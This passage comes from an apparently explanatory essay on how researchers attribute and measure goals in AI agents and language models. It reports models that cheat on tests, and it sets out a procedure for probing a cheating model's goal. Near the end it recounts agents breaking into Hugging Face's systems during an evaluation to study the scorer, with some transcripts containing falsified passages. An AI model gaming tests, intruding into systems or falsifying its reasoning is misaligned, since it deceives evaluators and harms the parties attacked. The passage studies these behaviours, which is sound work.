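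In another test, which gave a cleaner result, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models that cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After reading these documents and then learning to cheat, a model was more likely to judge actions that way when answering ethical questions. Neither reading the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect on its own. The reward never depended on answers about ethics.

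*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, offers a reason why the framing prompt works. If the prompt already makes a model likely to show some trait, training has less to change, just as the one-weight policy changes little once it nearly always picks A. Training then puts less pressure on the model to show the trait everywhere. The trait may still reappear when something in a later prompt triggers it. Tan and colleagues used only supervised learning in their experiments. The evidence for reinforcement learning is mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks.

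Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the influence of earlier training in much simpler systems. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 later trained on a second. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and used the scores to predict the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

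The agents' first goals affected their choices even after training on the second. In a simplified version of Brown and Young's model of this effect, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until they add up to 2.

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
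| After training on a red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Because red was already worth 1 when the second stage began, the ring needed to gain only half a point. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent trained in both stages prefers the cross, by about 62 to 38 under the formula that Brown and Young use, while the agent trained only on the red ring prefers the ring, by about 73 to 27. Both agents were last rewarded for the red ring.

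The full model allows some features to count for more than others. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the table suggests. The details also do not carry over easily from one setting to another. Shape usually counted for more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

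This evidence counts against the simplest version of Belrose and Pope's view, in which a goal is just a label people attach to behaviour afterwards. A few numbers calculated from the training record predicted choices the agents had not yet made. But the numbers might summarise many separate habits, so a reductionist can accept the result.

### Testing a goal against its rivals

A reader can take four steps to find out whether one of the cheating models has the goal of making tests pass.

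1. List the rival goals that fit the training record. The model might instead be using whatever tricks the prompt mentions, or doing what it takes developers to approve of. The list should include goals from earlier stages of training and steps on the way to the reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for opening chests, which required keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen.

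2. Find conditions in which the rivals come apart. Easier problems with correct tests would be a poor choice here, because a model could pass them honestly whichever goal it had. Wrong tests with a different prompt would be better.

3. Write down what each rival predicts before running the test, along with how often the result would occur by accident, as with the invisible coin.

4. Run the test under conditions that training did not include. Developers who train on the result will need a new test afterwards. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends something similar, which is to judge a system by measures of the intended behaviour that played no part in its training, as well as by new examples of the measures that did.

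For the cheating model, the predictions might be:

| Rival goal | Wrong tests, no hint about tricks | Wrong tests, prompt describes the tricks and forbids them |
|---|---|---|
| Make the tests pass | Looks for a way to cheat | Cheats |
| Use tricks that the prompt mentions | Writes honest code | Cheats |
| Do what developers seem to approve of | Probably writes honest code | Writes honest code |

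Using only one condition would not distinguish between two of the rival hypotheses. If the model cheats in both, the hypothesis that its goal is to make tests pass has led to a correct prediction that could have been wrong, so it is no longer an empty explanation of the cheating in training. A goal that nobody listed might still predict the same results, as the goal of heading for the wall did until someone built a wall that the agent could run through.

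## Whether the goal lies in the system or in the description

Someone playing chess against a computer usually predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to win. She treats it as rational, works out what it should believe about the position, and expects it to make the move that best serves its aim. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, from which she would calculate the machine's next state from its circuits, and the design stance, from which she would rely on what its parts are supposed to do. He also thought that even people have only derived intentionality.

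The intentional stance doesn't require a selection history. Millikan's accidental double would have goals from its first moment, because we could predict its behaviour by supposing that it wanted things. A speaker who uses "goal" this way can ignore how a system was trained and what its trainers wanted. But the goal then seems to depend on the person making the prediction, who has purposes of her own.

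### The regress and the reply

Taking a stance towards something requires a mind with goals and beliefs. The chess player wants to predict the next move and believes that the machine knows the rules. If she has these states only because somebody takes the intentional stance towards her, then that person needs an interpreter too, and so on. The series either never ends, goes in a circle, or stops at a mind that has goals without being interpreted. In the last case some intentionality would be original, which Dennett denied.

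Dennett's reply, developed in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", is that a goal depends on a pattern in behaviour that exists whether or not anyone notices it. He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. For example, "01, five hundred times" describes a string of a thousand digits. If a few digits are wrong, the description plus a list of exceptions is still much shorter than the string. In an earlier essay he imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He thought they would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

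This stops the regress because the stance only has to be one that would work if somebody took it, just as sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. The same point also separates Dennett from Kant, who thought we need to see organisms as if they were designed because of the limits of human understanding.

But many real patterns have nothing to do with goals. A planet's orbit can be described very briefly without giving the planet a goal. So a description that includes a goal has to improve on those that leave it out. Dennett also accepted that two interpreters might credit a person with different beliefs, each making some wrong predictions, with no deeper fact to show which was right. His reply therefore removes the circularity but allows more than one correct answer.

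### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer treats the move as the decision and getting the cheese as the possible target.

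2. Choose a candidate goal by giving each outcome a value, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

3. Work out how something pursuing that goal would behave. Since a clumsy mouse may also be after cheese, the method considers every level of success. For each level it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more about the mouse. This gives

   probability of moving towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

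   where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost never misses. The value that best fits this mouse is about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8.

4. Compare this prediction with a coin toss. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The goal-based prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19.

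MacDermott and colleagues define their measure by how well we can predict behaviour on the hypothesis that it is "optimising" something. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. The measure does not presuppose a mind in the mouse, because "optimising", though it sounds purposive, stands for a formula with one adjustable number in the calculation.

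Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the formula allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse's score could have a minus sign, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

The observer's influence comes from the first two steps. Suppose that a second observer thinks the mouse simply likes the left-hand side, and gives +1 to ending up there and −1 to ending up on the right. The same method gives these scores:

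| Candidate goal | Cheese on either side equally often | Cheese always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Go left | 0 | 0.19 |

When the cheese's position varies, the goal that the second observer attributes to the mouse predicts its behavior no better than a coin toss, since the mouse goes left half the time. The two observers' goals predict equally well if the cheese is always on the left. The CoinRun agent's training levels also failed to distinguish between two goals, and the researchers told them apart by moving the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system.

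The choice of variables can also make a score meaningless. Anything that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed towards behaving that way, so a language model would score highly for "aiming" at whatever text it produced. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding a system's own actions from the possible targets. The opposite mistake is to omit the variable that matters. If the mouse is heading for a warm lamp that nobody recorded, it may get a low score, which would show only that the observer lacked evidence.

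An observer with no particular goal in mind can use a program to search a large class of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with agents that moved optimally through a grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four, the agents' scores for the actual reward fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best score from the search stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest rewarded squares and a narrower goal than the real one predicted their moves better. The observer didn't have to propose that goal, but the program could choose only from goals about the agent's position in the grid.

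### Whether anything is being measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, behaviour can't affect whether the goal is reached. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse always "collects" the black hole. They take such cases to show that the measure fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it.

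MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. This prevents the measure from implying that the mouse wants the black hole, but a hungry mouse in an empty grid also scores zero. That is acceptable if the score measures evidence of wanting, since the mouse's moves in that grid give us none. It would be a serious fault if the score were meant to measure the wanting itself.

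Rajcic and Søgaard have a better objection, about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition, and no finite set of tests will distinguish all the resulting goals. The frog that snaps at flies presented a similar problem. But an observer doesn't need to distinguish all the mouse's possible goals. Someone setting a trap needs to know whether the mouse will come for cheddar, and can find out by putting some down. The objection shows that no description of a goal is final, but one description can still be better supported than another.

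Their example of two mice is harder to answer. A mouse that walks away from the cheese while the other watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we have to consider what each expects the other to do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measures designed for one agent in a passive environment may therefore fail for the systems we most want to understand, which interact with people and with each other. This practical limit doesn't imply that the mice have no goals.

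Measuring goal-directedness from inside a system can still depend on the observer's choices. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, Llama-2-7B. They had fine-tuned some copies using the error on a single word or part of a word in each text, and others using the error on all of them. The first kind of training was meant to resemble rare rewards, which they associate with far-sighted pursuit of a goal. The classifier could usually tell the copies apart, even when the researchers had fine-tuned them on a different set of mathematics problems. But it detected how the copies had been trained, and calling that "goal-directedness" depends on the researchers' assumption that one kind of training produces more of it.

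Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work at all, because two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states, and because part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse learns to search for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave each network's weights to a second classifier, which identified the task no better than chance.

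That experiment only weakly supports their conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Raw weights are also an unpromising place to look, because reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing what the network does. Their argument about the yellow mouse is stronger. Even someone who could read its internal states perfectly would also need to know what is yellow in its surroundings to say that it was searching for cheese.

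Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is true of MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but fit can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on the key and the lock, not on what the locksmith thinks. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

### Relative like velocity

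Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They take agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can attribute it to a system only relative to a frame of reference. A frame consists of four choices:

- A boundary. Someone feeling her way with a stick may or may not include the stick as part of herself.
- A set of causes. A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls over, but whether the fall counts as the wall's own action depends on which causes we include.
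- A test for meaningful goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- A standard for adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and otherwise not.

Velocity is also relative, but that doesn't make it circular. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Both statements are true, and neither requires an observer with a mind. In the same way, "this mouse scores 0.19 for getting cheese, given these variables" is true for everyone, including people who would have chosen other variables. The observer's interests explain why she asked about cheese, but they don't affect the answer.

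The comparison only partly holds. Physicists have a rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and people in both frames agree about some things, such as how fast the passenger is approaching the door at the front of her carriage. There is no comparable rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for warmth. Abel and colleagues have also not yet defined their frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one.

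The other difference concerns their third choice. A platform contains no information about how fast the passenger is walking, but a test for meaningful goals could already contain the verdict on whether an agent has one. If an observer's test is "living things have meaningful goals and machines do not", then her conclusion that a trained agent has no goal would be circular, because it just repeats her frame. A test that requires attributing a goal to improve predictions by a stated amount would not be circular, because the observer would have to examine the agent to find out whether it passed.

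Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Moving the cheese can show that "go left" is a worse account of the mouse than "get the cheese", whereas no experiment could show that the platform is a better frame than the train. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be one principle for choosing frames. A goal would then still be relative to a set of variables, but an observer could be wrong about it.

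### What tests on language models found

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability. They first tested models on small tasks, such as estimating the height of a block from unreliable measurements, and then on larger tasks made up of the small ones, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Their measure is

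(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model's skill at measuring should allow it to reach 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests the measure captured something about the models and not just about one task. The models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

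The researchers wrote the goal in the prompt, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short. A low score for building towers might then be a sign of another goal that nobody measured.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, move one square at a time through a grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of its runs, though the prompt had not asked for keys. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75 per cent were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games.

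They also trained probes, small networks meant to read specific information from a larger network's activity, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal states. Averaged over the different kinds of grid, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. A model that misjudges where the goal is can still be trying to reach it, and a score based only on behaviour would not show this.

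Some of the matches counted in this figure will occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves. Across all moves, the real grid was a slightly better predictor than the reconstructed map. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal states directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore leave open whether the map they read was causing the moves.

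*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also describes attempts to read sub-goals from inside language models and to change them. Another language model judged whether the results matched the intended sub-goal, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements. So even a study of internal states needs a person or a model to decide what counts as a match.

Dennett's stance ascribes beliefs as well as goals, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models act as if they have beliefs. If a model acts as if it believes something to a certain degree, its answers to many different questions about the same case should be consistent enough to reconstruct from a single number for that degree. The probabilities that models stated in words worked relatively well as this number, especially for the most capable models. This supports describing these models as having beliefs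 in decision problems like those tested, but leaves open whether they have minds.

### A motive in an incident report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. This ascribes a goal in Dennett's style, because it explains what the agents did by what they apparently wanted, without mentioning what training had selected them for.

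The attack alone could not establish the agents' motive, since agents looking for answers might have attacked the same company. The investigators, from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These showed that the agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. An agent with that belief would gain little from a stolen answer and much from learning how the scoring worked. The belief and the motive together therefore explain the agents' interest in the scorer better than a wish for answers alone.

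METR also describes the weaknesses of this evidence. The records were incomplete, and the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. A model may also give a written reason that did not produce its action. Written reasoning is better evidence where it agrees with what the agents told one another and what they then did.

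Another possibility is that agents want to understand the scorer only in order to pass, just as the frog gets food by catching a speck. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by convincing new agents that a correct answer is enough to pass, however they obtain it. Agents that only want to pass should then lose interest in the scorer. If the new agents keep studying it when they have nothing to gain, the goal of understanding the scorer predicts their behaviour better than the goal of passing.
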